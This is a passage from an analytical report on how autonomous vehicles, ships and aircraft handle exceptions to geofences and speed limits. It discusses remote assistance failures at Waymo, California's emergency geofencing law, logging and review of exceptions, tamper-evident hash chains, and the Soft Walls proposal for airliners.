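This arrangement makes sense for a stationary car. The car works out which paths are physically possible, and a human decides whether there is good enough reason to break the rule. The arrangement would be useless for an emergency swerve, because the car has to stop first. The Act leaves such emergencies to the vehicle's accident-avoidance system, which must give human life the highest priority.

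The Act sets no limit in seconds for the supervisor's answer, and there seem to be no public figures on how often supervisors approve manoeuvres or how long they take. The German law is therefore a useful model for dividing the decision, but it is not yet evidence that the division works on busy roads.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that this is right. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

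San Francisco's county transportation authority counted more than 1,500 stalled Waymos (SFCTA, 2026). *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. The same car could stop several times, so fewer than 1,500 cars may have been involved.

The stoppages delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at the substation. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Lurie finally phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the road, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo complied. Roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve more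 than 60 cars, and emergency crews moved at least two themselves.

Such a queue can grow within minutes. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each assistant needed 30 seconds to deal with a request, together they could answer 140 a minute. If the cars sent 200 a minute, the queue would grow by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request would have 600 others ahead of it and wait more than four minutes.

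On an ordinary day, cars request help independently of one another, so a small team can serve a large fleet. In a power cut, many cars request help at once, and the delays get worse because a car waiting for an answer may block the cars behind it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may need to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

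Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune he saw the episode as a failure of operational management. Waymo's account supports this. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not adapted them to a larger one.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This moves part of the decision from the assistant to the car. That is reasonable here because a car may lawfully cross a dark junction after stopping and taking its turn, so it needs no exception. It would be riskier to let a car make part of the decision to cross a solid line.

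One person could approve an exception for a whole group of cars. If a fallen tree blocked a street, for example, an assistant could let every car that arrived in the next hour cross the solid line there, provided the car's own sensors showed that the opposite lane was clear. If 50 cars arrived, the assistants would answer one question instead of 50. But a mistake would also affect all 50 cars, so it would be sensible to have a second person check the approval.

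At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many staff it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). It also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the company could cope with a larger power cut or an earthquake.

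### The wrong answer about a school bus

More staff would not have prevented the incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, records no collision. Five other vehicles, all human-driven, also passed the bus illegally. But the Waymo had been the first to stop, and it would have complied with the law if it had stayed there until the bus retracted its arms.

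The assistant did not knowingly authorise an exception. The car sent a query about what its sensors were detecting, and the false answer removed its reason to wait. This helps explain why the mistake happened even though the software made the final decision. The software can reject a suggested path if the sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject the answer to a query it sent because its own reading was uncertain.

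One solution is to treat the assistant's answer as evidence rather than fact. Suppose the car's software estimates a 90% probability that the bus is loading children, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent of the software's, a "No" lowers the probability to about 16%, which is still far too high for the car to drive past. It could wait or ask a second assistant. A wrong "Yes" would only delay the car, so it could accept that answer from one person.

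The violation on 12 January was one of many. Austin's school district counted five in November 2025 after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem, according to Shepardson (2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March. The remote assistant's mistake explains the January violation, but there is no public evidence that such mistakes caused most of the others.

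The district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem. This would have created a keep-out zone for a few hours a day. The district says Waymo refused. A temporary zone would have been a modest burden and would have protected children from errors by both the software and the assistants, but the district needed the company's consent.

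### The Cruise delay in Austin

A remote assistant may also have no good option to approve. In June 2023, cars parked illegally on a narrow Austin street blocked the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and caused a significant traffic delay. *Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Delay Incident and Rapid Response* (2025), a conference paper on the case, examines how Cruise's control centre helped two of its cars. It concludes that the outcome was "good and reasonable", given how hard the blockage was to get around.

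The paper also mentions that Cruise's pre-programmed routes avoided the major streets, so a geographic limit may have contributed to the delay by sending the cars along smaller ones. An assistant with the power to lift that limit could have sent later cars along a main road. Lifting it would not have helped a car already stuck between parked vehicles, because that car needed someone to move the vehicles or a safe way to reverse.

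### What Senator Markey found

The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo told Markey that the figure would reveal trade secrets and be a poor measure of its software, because the car resolves most questions before an assistant replies. That may be true, but the number of requests still matters to a city that wants to know how many assistants are needed to keep the cars moving in an emergency.

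Markey also criticised Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company used overseas staff. Waymo replied that it trains these assistants in local road rules, and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events.

The one-way signal delay also varied between companies. May Mobility's was usually between 100 and 140 milliseconds, but could reach 500. Motional's was 300 milliseconds from the car to the assistant and 80 on the way back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. According to the report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

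These delays matter most when a person is steering. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, far enough to hit a pedestrian who steps out beside it. When a stationary car is waiting for advice, the same delay is trivial compared with the time a person needs to read the question.

The recorded failures also give little support to Markey's focus on distance. Markey asks in his report whether the assistant in the school bus case held an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The NTSB had already placed the assistant in Novi, Michigan, and the bus's stop arms were still out after the reply, so an image half a second old would have shown them too. In San Francisco, the cars waited minutes because no assistant was free, whereas signal delay is measured in milliseconds.

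Markey's concern about licences is more justified when assistants approve exceptions than when they answer simple questions about what a camera shows. An assistant who approves crossing a solid line must know whether the law allows it on that road. An American licence is some evidence of that knowledge, but testing assistants on the rules of each city where they work would be better.

Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA asking it to investigate the companies' practices, though he accepts that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. According to the Office of Senator Markey (2026), he was also preparing a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and delays, and impose a duty to report. California already requires companies that want to test driverless cars there to state their average and maximum delays and describe how they tested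 that their operations can cope with them.

### California's 30-second rule

Emergency officials often know things that a remote assistant cannot see, such as which street the ambulances will use next. Section 38751 of the California Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw) gives them several ways to act on that knowledge. It has applied since 1 July 2026 to companies whose cars have no human operator on board.

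Each company must keep a free telephone line for officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the situation of all the company's cars on public roads. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, though heavy goods vehicles are exempt from this requirement. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

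The 30-second limit covers only the start of the conversation. The official still has to explain the problem, the operator has to find the right car, and the car has to move. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told the March hearing that firefighters sometimes reached a remote operator who could not move the car. Still, 30 seconds would be a great improvement on 53 minutes, if companies can meet the limit when every dispatcher in a city calls at once.

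The law also lets an official order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area by sending the company an "emergency geofencing message". The company must "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of receiving the message, but it does not have to clear the area in that time. A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second could be 1.6 kilometres away when the message arrives and still enter the area before the deadline. A car already inside needs time to drive out, and one boxed in by traffic may not be able to leave.

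A stricter draft rule from the California DMV (2025) would have barred driverless cars from the area until the agency that sent the message let them return. The DMV's revision (2026) replaced this ban with a duty to issue directions to the cars, which matches the statute. The ban would have given crews more certainty, but a company could have broken it just because one of its cars was stuck in traffic when the message arrived.

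The message may identify the place by coordinates, an address or an intersection. An intersection is a point, so somebody has to decide how far the zone extends around it. Californian officials could avoid a zone that is too small, like the one after the Austin shooting, by always including a radius. They must state how long the zone will last, and they can extend that time.

There is still no well-documented case of an official using such a message, even during the Fourth of July gridlock in San Francisco. The timetable may partly explain this, because a company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information after an official gives notice of wanting to use the system. If San Francisco had given notice on 1 July, the company could have taken until mid-August.

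At the March hearing, the city's emergency management and fire departments had asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices into its software, but Waymo's representative could not commit to that. The new law gives officials a power that does not depend on such a commitment. The federal bill that Representative Mullin introduced in July 2026 would create national standards for keeping driverless cars out of the way of emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

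Section 38751 makes it easier to impose a limit than to lift one. An official can close an area to a whole fleet with one message, but the section does not list any traffic rules that a car may break when an official directs it to move. This caution makes sense because a prankster's false geofencing message would send robotaxis on a longer route, while false permission to drive on the pavement might lead them to hit someone.

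### The person on board

A person on board can see the scene and needs no radio link. On a crewed ship, that person is usually the master, who has the training and authority to depart from the normal rules. A robotaxi passenger has neither. California's rules define a passenger as someone who may summon the vehicle or choose a destination but has no role in operating it.

Police officers and firefighters have more authority. If a car has controls that let someone on board move it, section 38751 requires the company to train these responders and give them access to the controls in an emergency. An officer used such controls to end the first Austin blockage quickly. Driving the car by hand also works when the software rejects a remote assistant's advice. But it takes an officer away from the emergency, and it isn't possible in a car without manual controls.

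Passengers could at least be able to request an exception. In a Tesla robotaxi, a rider can request help and talk to a remote operator, who can change the destination. If a passenger had chest pains, an operator could in principle let the car drive the last 200 metres to a hospital outside the service area, provided the company's rules and the car's software allowed it. The operator could question the passenger first, which would make it harder to invent an emergency to get a longer ride.

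A passenger whose attacker is already pulling at the door may not have 30 seconds to wait for authorisation. Any exception that lets the car reverse over a solid line to escape must already be in its software.

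## How can an exception be recorded and reviewed?

When a machine has no time to ask permission, people can only check its decision afterwards, which requires a record of what happened and someone to read it. Since 2008, ships that use an exception to an American speed limit protecting whales have had to record it in their logbooks. No agency collects these records, so nobody knows how often ships have used the exception. A machine can store far better evidence than a logbook and make it hard to alter, but someone still has to read it.

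### A speed limit with a logged exception

About 380 North Atlantic right whales remain, and collisions with vessels are one of the main threats to them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) therefore limits most vessels of 65 feet or longer to 10 knots in certain areas off the US East Coast at certain times of year. Coordinates define these areas, as with a geofence, but the rule limits speed, not entry. NOAA chose 10 knots because the probability that a collision kills the whale rises most between 10 and 14 knots.

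A large ship can be hard to steer at low speed in strong wind or current, so the rule, 50 CFR 224.105, contains an exception. The table divides the exception into six parts, based on the Federal Register's *Correction; Restatement of Final Rule To Remove the Sunset Provision* (2014). A "pilot" here is a local expert who guides ships in and out of port.

| Part | Right whale rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Weather or water conditions "severely restrict" the vessel's ability to manoeuvre |
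| Authority | The pilot confirms the need, or the master if there is no pilot on board |
| Scope | Only the speed necessary to manoeuvre safely |
| Duration | No fixed limit, but the need must continue |
| Record | Reasons, speed, position, time and duration in the logbook, signed and dated by the master |
| Review | None specified |

The first five parts would also suit a machine that crosses a geofence. The rule lacks the sixth part because it does not require anyone to receive or read the entry.

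The exception is also too narrow for medical emergencies, because it covers only difficulty in manoeuvring. If a passenger has a heart attack 20 nautical miles from port, the ship needs two hours to get there at the 10-knot limit and one hour at 20 knots, so a master who followed the rule would lose an hour. The rule exempts vessels owned or operated by the federal government, and state law enforcement vessels on search and rescue duty, but not an ordinary ship with a medical emergency.

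### What the logbooks could not show

NOAA reviewed the rule in 2020. According to the abstract of its *North Atlantic Right Whale (Eubalaena glacialis) Vessel Speed Rule Assessment*, compliance reached 81% in the 2018–2019 season. The Marine Mammal Commission (2021), a federal agency that commented on the review, reported that compliance had been 53% soon after the rule began. But compliance was below 25% among the largest commercial ships outside four south-eastern ports.

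Larger ships broadcast their position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so NOAA can tell from these signals that a ship exceeded 10 knots, but not why. The reason should be in the logbook, which stays on the ship. NOAA's *Implementation of Vessel Speed Restrictions to Reduce the Threat of Ship Collisions* explains that an operator under investigation may show the entry to NOAA's officers to justify the speed, and that the officers have no other way to judge whether the deviation was legitimate.

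NOAA therefore had to judge use of the exception indirectly in its 2020 review. At Charleston, South Carolina, only 13% of passages involved two-way traffic of the largest container ships, and fewer than 3% of wind readings exceeded 30 knots. Groundings had not increased since the rule took effect. NOAA concluded that safety probably did not explain or justify most of the speeding in port channels.

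Lang, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) found in *Compliance with Ship Speed Regulations* that compliance at Charleston and Savannah was close to zero. About 87.5% of position reports in their Charleston channel data from April 2017 and April 2018 showed a speed above the limit. They suggest that ships used the exception on nearly every passage. A follow-up, *Ship Strike Risk North Atlantic Right Whales in Charleston and Savannah*, calls the apparent use of the exception unjustified on most passages. But Lang and colleagues had no access to the logbooks, so they could not tell whether a pilot had invoked the exception or ignored the limit. NOAA would need to tighten the exception if pilots were invoking it, and enforce the limit if they were ignoring it.

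The pilots feared losing control at 10 knots in Charleston's channel, which is 1,000 feet wide but gives the largest ships only about 800 feet to use. A US Army Corps of Engineers simulator test supported their concern. Pilots steered two very large ships past each other in simulated 30-knot winds. At 10 knots the ships moved partly sideways and were harder to steer, while at 13 to 14 knots the pilots controlled them better.

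The simulation supports an exception in extreme conditions, but only up to the speed the ship needs. In the 2018–2019 season, the top speed of the largest container ships averaged almost 16 knots per passage, although extreme conditions were rare. A reviewer with the logbooks could have checked whether the wind and traffic justified any exception, and then whether the ship had gone faster than necessary.

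Such a review would have been manageable. Lang and colleagues counted roughly ten passages a day at Charleston, or about 1,860 in a six-month season. NOAA estimates that an entry takes five minutes to write. If every passage needed an entry, crews would spend 155 hours a season writing them. An official who took two minutes to compare each entry with wind and traffic data would need 62 hours a season.

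### The attempt to collect the records

In the Federal Register's *Amendments to the North Atlantic Right Whale Vessel Strike Reduction Rule* (2022), NOAA proposed replacing the logbook entry with an online report within 48 hours. The report would identify the vessel and give its draught, the start and end of the deviation, the wind and current, and whether traffic in a dredged channel was one-way or two-way. The master and any pilot would attest to the report's accuracy.

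The current matters because the rule limits speed over the ground, while a rudder's effect depends on speed through the water. A ship carried forward by a 2-knot current is moving through the water at only 8 knots when it reaches the 10-knot limit, so it may have a better reason to exceed the limit than a ship in still water.

NOAA also proposed an exception for emergencies that threaten a person's health, safety or life, which would have covered the passenger with the heart attack. Another exception would have let vessels under 65 feet exceed 10 knots during a gale warning without filing a report. An investigator could confirm the warning in the public weather record, but that record would not show whether a particular boat needed the extra speed. The proposal also clarified that anyone claiming an exception had to prove that it applied.

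Besides improving reporting, the proposal would have enlarged the slow areas and extended the speed limit to most vessels between 35 and 65 feet. It drew about 90,000 comments. NOAA withdrew it in January 2025 because the agency did not have time to finish the rule before the administration ended, according to the Federal Register's *Amendments to the North Atlantic Right Whale Vessel Strike Reduction Rule* (2025). The old logbook requirement remained in force.

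In March 2026 NOAA said it was considering replacing the seasonal limits with other protected areas and technology for avoiding whales. In its Federal Register notice (2026), NOAA asked how to give operators "greater flexibility" under the exception, but did not propose collecting the logbook entries. The Marine Mammal Commission (2026) urged NOAA to develop electronic reporting because there was still no way to gather information from the logbooks. It also advised NOAA to keep the existing limits until alternatives had proved more protective.

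An executive order addressed the speed rule in September, according to Trade Only Today's *Vessel Speed Rule Addressed in Executive Order* (2026). In November, NOAA Fisheries' *Reducing Vessel Strikes to North Atlantic Right Whales* still described the 10-knot limit as mandatory.

### Aircraft pilots and hospital staff

Under American aviation law (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command may depart from the general flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and must send a written report only if the FAA asks for one. The drone rule described earlier works the same way. A ship's master, by contrast, must always write an entry, though perhaps nobody will read it.

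The aviation rule reduces paperwork by requiring pilots to report a deviation only when the FAA asks, but the FAA can ask only if it learns of the deviation. Air traffic controllers will often notice deviations in busy airspace. An uncrewed boat far from shore has no controller watching it, so most of its exceptions might remain unknown if it reported them only on request.

Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. They restrict which records each employee may open, but a doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need a record immediately. Many systems therefore have a "break-glass" function, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm. The doctor gives a reason, and the system opens the record at once and logs the access so that someone can check it later.

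In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined how such an exception worked in Norwegian healthcare. Staff had used it to open the records of more than half the patients. The researchers concluded that it was used too often to count as exceptional. The log was also too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or of little use to a reviewer.

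Many of these accesses may have been legitimate, since the normal permissions evidently did not match the way staff worked. In that case the hospital should change the permissions first, because a reviewer can't easily find a nosy employee among thousands of routine entries. Figures on how many break-glass accesses hospitals review are harder to find. Without them, it is hard to judge from the number of exceptions whether the safeguard works.

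If a delivery robot crosses the same geofence under an exception every morning, the operator should find out whether the boundary is in the wrong place or the trigger for the exception is too broad. Approving each crossing separately would not fix the cause.

### What a machine should record

The person who reviews an exception needs to know what the machine detected, what it was not supposed to do, and what else it could have done. A useful log therefore contains at least the following:

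- **Sensor evidence.** The log needs the original images and measurements as well as the software's interpretation. "Person, 91%" cannot be checked without the picture. The machine can keep the last 30 seconds in temporary memory and save them permanently when it considers an exception. Two minutes of video at 10 megabits per second takes only 150 megabytes.
- **The rule and the map.** The entry should identify the limit and the edition of the map, so that an investigator can distinguish a bad rule from an outdated boundary.
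- **Rejected alternatives.** A crossing may look necessary until the reviewer sees that the planner had found a lawful route that took ten seconds longer.
- **The approver.** If a person approved the crossing, the log should include the question, the information that person saw, the answer and the time of each. For a ship under the MASS Code, this would include the master's approval of a changed voyage plan.
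- **The software version.** Engineers need the same version and settings to replay the decision. An updated program might choose differently and hide the original fault.

A record of who approved an exception can be decisive in finding the cause of a violation. Investigators could attribute the Waymo school-bus violation of January 2026 to a remote assistant because they knew both the question the car had sent and the assistant's answer. If the log had contained only the car's movements, they might have blamed its cameras.

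A log that starts only when a machine crosses a boundary will record unjustified exceptions, but not cases in which the machine should have made an exception and didn't. If a boat detects a possible swimmer, rejects the direct route through a closed area and goes around, the log will have no entry because the boat never crossed the boundary. Designers should therefore also record cases in which the software considered an exception and refused it. These records would still omit swimmers the boat never detected. To find those cases, a reviewer would have to compare the boat's route with distress calls and reports from other vessels.

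### A complete entry

The following entry is invented and uses the earlier example of the patrol boat and the divers' area.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 412; opened 14:02:07, closed 14:14:30, 3 May |
| Machine | Patrol boat 3; navigation software 8.2.1; zone map issued at 06:00 |
| Limit | Keep-out zone D17, divers at work |
| Exception | R4, person in danger in the water |
| Evidence of emergency | Camera: person 91%, float 7%; thermal camera: warm object; video saved from 14:01:37 |
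| Evidence about divers | No diving flag or support boat visible; sonar clear, but may miss divers |
| Rejected alternatives | Detour: 5 minutes; waiting for the harbour rescue boat: 12 minutes |
| Approval | Remote operator 7 saw the video and map; request 14:02:10, approval 14:02:28 |
| Permitted crossing | One corridor 20 metres wide; maximum 5 metres per second; permission ends 14:04:28 |
| Action | Entered 14:02:40; left 14:03:16 after 180 metres; reached person 14:03:28 |
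| Outcome | Person held on to the boat until the rescue boat arrived at 14:14; no other injuries |
| Review, 9 May | Harbour authority: exception justified. Divers had left at 13:40, but their supervisor had not cancelled the zone. Supervisors must now cancel zones when they leave |

The permission covered one corridor and ended after two minutes, so the boat could not use it to patrol the rest of the divers' area. The review also found a fault in the map that would have delayed the next boat.

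The reviewer should judge the decision by the information available at 14:02:28. The divers had already gone, but neither the boat nor the operator had that information, so the empty zone does not prove that the decision was good. If the "person" had turned out to be a float, the crossing would have been unnecessary, but the operator might still have made a reasonable decision. The log should therefore keep the outcome separate from the original evidence.

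### How to detect a changed entry

The owner of a machine may have a reason to alter its log after an accident. A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text or file into a short code, and changing a single character of the original produces a completely different code. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

*h*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*entry*<sub>n</sub>, *h*<sub>n−1</sub>)

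Here *H* is the hash function and *h*<sub>n</sub> is the code for entry number *n*. If someone changes entry 412 to hide that the boat crossed before the operator approved, the code for that entry no longer matches. Neither does any later code, because each one depends on the one before it.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes from entry 412 onwards. To make this detectable, the boat can send its latest code to an outside body, such as the harbour authority, every few minutes. The code does not reveal the contents of the log, but if the owner replaces earlier entries, the recalculated codes will not match the authority's copy. The authority can also use its copy to detect that the owner has deleted the end of the log. The boat can also sign each entry with a secret key held in a protected chip, which shows that the entry came from that boat.

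A paper logbook is easier to falsify, because a master could backdate an entry after learning of an investigation. NOAA's proposed 48-hour reporting deadline would have made this harder, because the agency would have received the report before most investigations began.

A hash chain cannot detect entries that were false when written or entries that are missing because the machine never wrote them. An independent record can reveal some of both. AIS data showed that ships were speeding off Charleston even though NOAA did not have their logbooks. A harbour authority could compare a boat's track with its log and ask about any crossing that was not logged. If the boat can switch off or falsify its position signal, the authority will need another source, such as radar.

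### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems. It requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use and report safety problems to the authorities, so someone will probably review at least some of the data.

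UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, shows how such a recorder works. In its original form, it requires an entry when:

- the system switches on or off
- the system asks the driver to take over
- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends
- the car begins a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition
- the car detects a collision or a serious failure

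Each entry has a date and time and, where appropriate, a reason. Investigators must be able to identify the software version. The recorder must hold 2,500 entries, roughly six months of use, and be protected against manipulation.

The data listed in Regulation No. 157 mainly help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, and are too brief to justify an exception. If an entry records only that an emergency manoeuvre occurred at 14:02, a reviewer cannot tell from it which line the car crossed, whether the opposite lane was clear or what other paths the planner rejected. A manufacturer that wants to defend such decisions would have to store more data.

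Germany's Road Traffic Act already requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store the number and times of the manoeuvres that the vehicle's technical supervisor approves. A reviewer would also need the images the supervisor saw to judge whether an approval was right.

### When the record is not enough

Even a perfect record of a fatal collision cannot undo the harm, though it might prevent the next collision. Fewer than 70 female right whales are still reproducing, and the species can recover only if people kill less than one whale a year on average, so the population cannot spare even one. A record also cannot undo the harm if a patrol boat heading to a float hits a diver.

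The stated reason may also differ from the real cause. A ship's pilot might write "strong wind" out of habit when the ship is late, and a reviewer can check that against weather station records. With a machine, engineers can replay the decision without the stated reason. If they erase the swimmer from the patrol boat's images and the software still routes the boat through the divers' area, the swimmer did not cause the crossing. The real cause may be a badly weighted penalty for long routes. This test is especially useful for language models, which can give plausible explanations that don't match how they reached a decision.

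Engineers may have to run a replay many times because some software gives different answers to the same input. Replay is also limited because a camera image cannot show what lay outside the frame.

A log is unlikely to deter anyone unless someone reads it, and a quick response can change behaviour. NOAA and its partners now send automatic text messages to ships that exceed 10 knots in the slow areas. The Marine Mammal Commission reports that 63% of non-compliant vessels slowed down after an alert during a pilot project that began in Massachusetts in 2024. Some might have slowed down anyway, and compliance in that region was already high, so the alerts might work less well at Charleston. The alerts also don't show whether a crew was careless or in difficulty. NOAA could ask the crew to reply with a reason, which would create a record while the conditions were still easy to check.

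If there are too many entries to read, a reviewer can read a random sample. Suppose an official at Charleston reads 5% of a season's 1,860 entries, or 93, and recognises every false one among them. A pilot who makes one false entry has a 95% chance of escaping notice, while a pilot who makes 60 has about a 5% chance (0.95<sup>60</sup>). Because random checks usually catch habitual misuse but can easily miss a single serious case, the official should also read every entry that involves an injury, a near miss or a crossing without approval.

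## When is a limit without exceptions the better design?

Investigators can learn from a log that an exception was a mistake, but only after the harm has happened. If one mistaken crossing could kill hundreds of people, a designer may do better to allow no exceptions. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this case for airliners after the attacks of September 2001. His system, Soft Walls, had no off switch and would have stopped anyone in a cockpit from flying into a city centre.

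Soft Walls doesn't seem to have been installed on any airliner, but the argument applies to other machines. An absolute limit makes most sense when an unjustified crossing would do more harm than a justified one would prevent, or when people have a motive to fake an emergency. It makes least sense in cases such as a rescue boat at the edge of a usually empty diving area.

### How Soft Walls would have worked

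On a fly-by-wire airliner, a computer processes the pilot's control inputs before the aircraft responds. Lee wanted to add software at this stage that contained a database of no-fly zones. The aircraft would find its position from GPS and its own gyroscopes, according to Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism*.

If the pilot banked left towards a zone, the software would add a bank to the right. Space Daily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* (2003) describes this resistance as gentle at first and then increasingly forceful. It would feel to the pilot like fighting a strong wind. If the pilot demands the maximum left bank of 30 degrees and the software adds 10 degrees to the right, the aircraft still turns left, banked at 20 degrees. If the software adds 30 degrees, the aircraft flies straight, and if it adds more, the aircraft turns away from the zone.

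According to *Force field to repel hijacked planes*, the pilot would keep what Lee called "fine-grain control", enough to dodge another aircraft. But at the boundary the software would override the pilot, even if the only safe swerve led into the zone.

Guardrails, the safety filter on the F-16, similarly blends the pilot's commands with safe ones. Singletary and colleagues contrast this with older systems that take all control from the pilot at once.

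### Why there was no off switch

Lee's white paper, quoted in Salon, proposed to "prohibit override in any form". It called an override on the aircraft "out of the question" because a hijacker could use it. An override from the ground might be feasible, but attackers could target the radio link or the person authorising it.

Lee had the same objection to rival proposals. Northrop Grumman, a defence company, suggested fitting airliners with the electronics of its Global Hawk drone so that ground staff could land a hijacked plane. Soft Walls would have run entirely on board, but this system relied on a link to the ground. Lee pointed out that attackers could jam or hack that link, or take over the ground station and hijack planes from there.

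The avionics company Honeywell had started work on a similar system before the attacks. It offered a compromise in which pilots could have used special passwords to regain control, according to *Honeywell studies automated cockpit to prevent crashes* (Pope, 2008). But a hijacker who can threaten a crew can probably force them to reveal a password.

The case for a limit without exceptions depends on whom the limit is meant to stop. DJI's locks mainly stopped careless hobbyists, so they still gave some protection even though users could unlock them themselves. Soft Walls had to stop a determined attacker at the controls, who would first look for an exception to exploit.

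### Fifth Avenue and the Hudson

Lee argued that no emergency could justify landing an airliner on Fifth Avenue in New York: "You would really rather lose the aircraft and everyone aboard". This is convincing for the street itself, because a landing there would probably kill most of the people on board anyway, along with many on the ground.

The case for a limit without exceptions is less convincing when the limit concerns a vehicle's surroundings. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, beside Manhattan. All 155 people survived. According to GantNews, pilots cite this landing as a reason not to let a computer take over when an aircraft descends towards water.

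Soft Walls might have blocked the landing if its buffer had been too wide. An aircraft that banks at an angle *φ* turns in a circle of radius

*r* = *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 knots (129 metres per second) and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is 2.9 kilometres. The Hudson is only about 2 kilometres from Fifth Avenue in midtown, so a fixed buffer of that width would have closed the river. At 150 knots the radius is about 1.1 kilometres, and a buffer calculated from the aircraft's actual speed would have left the river open.

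The limit could therefore have stayed absolute without blocking this landing. Lee's argument justifies a strict limit around places where a crash would be catastrophic, but not around a wide margin that exists only to simplify the calculation.

Someone also has to choose those places. Lee acknowledged that where to put the zones was "partly a political, military, and ethical question". An article in Salon suggested that communities might lobby to have their main streets included, which could leave poor neighbourhoods as the only legal places for a failing aircraft to come down. With an absolute limit, the people who draw the map make these choices in advance, and a pilot who sees that a street is empty can't override their decision.

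### What pilots feared

An airline pilot told Salon that he could accept software that prevented a stall, but not software that "takes navigation into its own hands". Stall protection keeps the aircraft flying, which is nearly always what the pilot wants. A no-fly zone mainly protects people on the ground, whose interests may conflict with those of the people on board in an emergency.

Lee himself raised the problem of an engine fire near a zone. To avoid the zone, the software might send more fuel to the burning engine just when the pilot wanted to cut the fuel off. Designers could solve this without an exception to the boundary by forbidding the software to increase power to a burning engine and letting it steer away by banking. The aircraft would then need to start turning early enough to finish the turn on its remaining power.

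A false position is harder to handle. If the navigation signal is wrong, Soft Walls could steer an aircraft away from an open runway or fail to recognise a real zone. Lee planned for the system to fall back on gyroscopes and airport radio beacons. The designers would still have to decide what the system does when these sources disagree. Continuing to enforce the limit may endanger a normal flight, but suspending it would let anyone who can disrupt the signal turn the limit off.

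Duane Woerth, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, made a more general objection in VOA's *Reseachers Developing High-Tech Measures Against Airliner Terror Attacks*. He argued that pilots have to assume any component will fail at the worst possible time, so they must be able to overcome the failure. Lee replied that humans are not very reliable either. Woerth was worried about accidental faults and Lee about deliberate attacks. One switch can't address both concerns, because a hijacker could also use the switch that lets a crew override a faulty system.

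The lack of a disable switch matters more if the system often intervenes by mistake. Don Bateman, Honeywell's chief engineer for flight safety, wanted fewer than one unwanted activation per million flights, according to AeroSafety World (2008). A security consultant told Salon that the United States had about 35,000 flights a day. At one per million, American crews would have an unwanted activation about every 29 days. Bateman wanted to keep a disable switch until the system had proved reliable over millions of flights.

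### What became of the project

The Berkeley team produced several technical reports. *Implementation of Automatic Airspace Avoidance in an Advanced Flight Control System* (Rokhsaz, Steck and Gunbatar, 2007) cites Lee's proposal of October 2001, a two-dimensional specification from 2002, and Adam Cataldo's January 2004 master's report on the control algorithms. By July 2003 the team had done some testing, and Boeing had asked the Pentagon to pay for trials in realistic flight simulators. It is unclear whether the Pentagon agreed. Don Winter, who directed research and development at Boeing's Phantom Works division, told New Scientist that pilots were "openly hostile".

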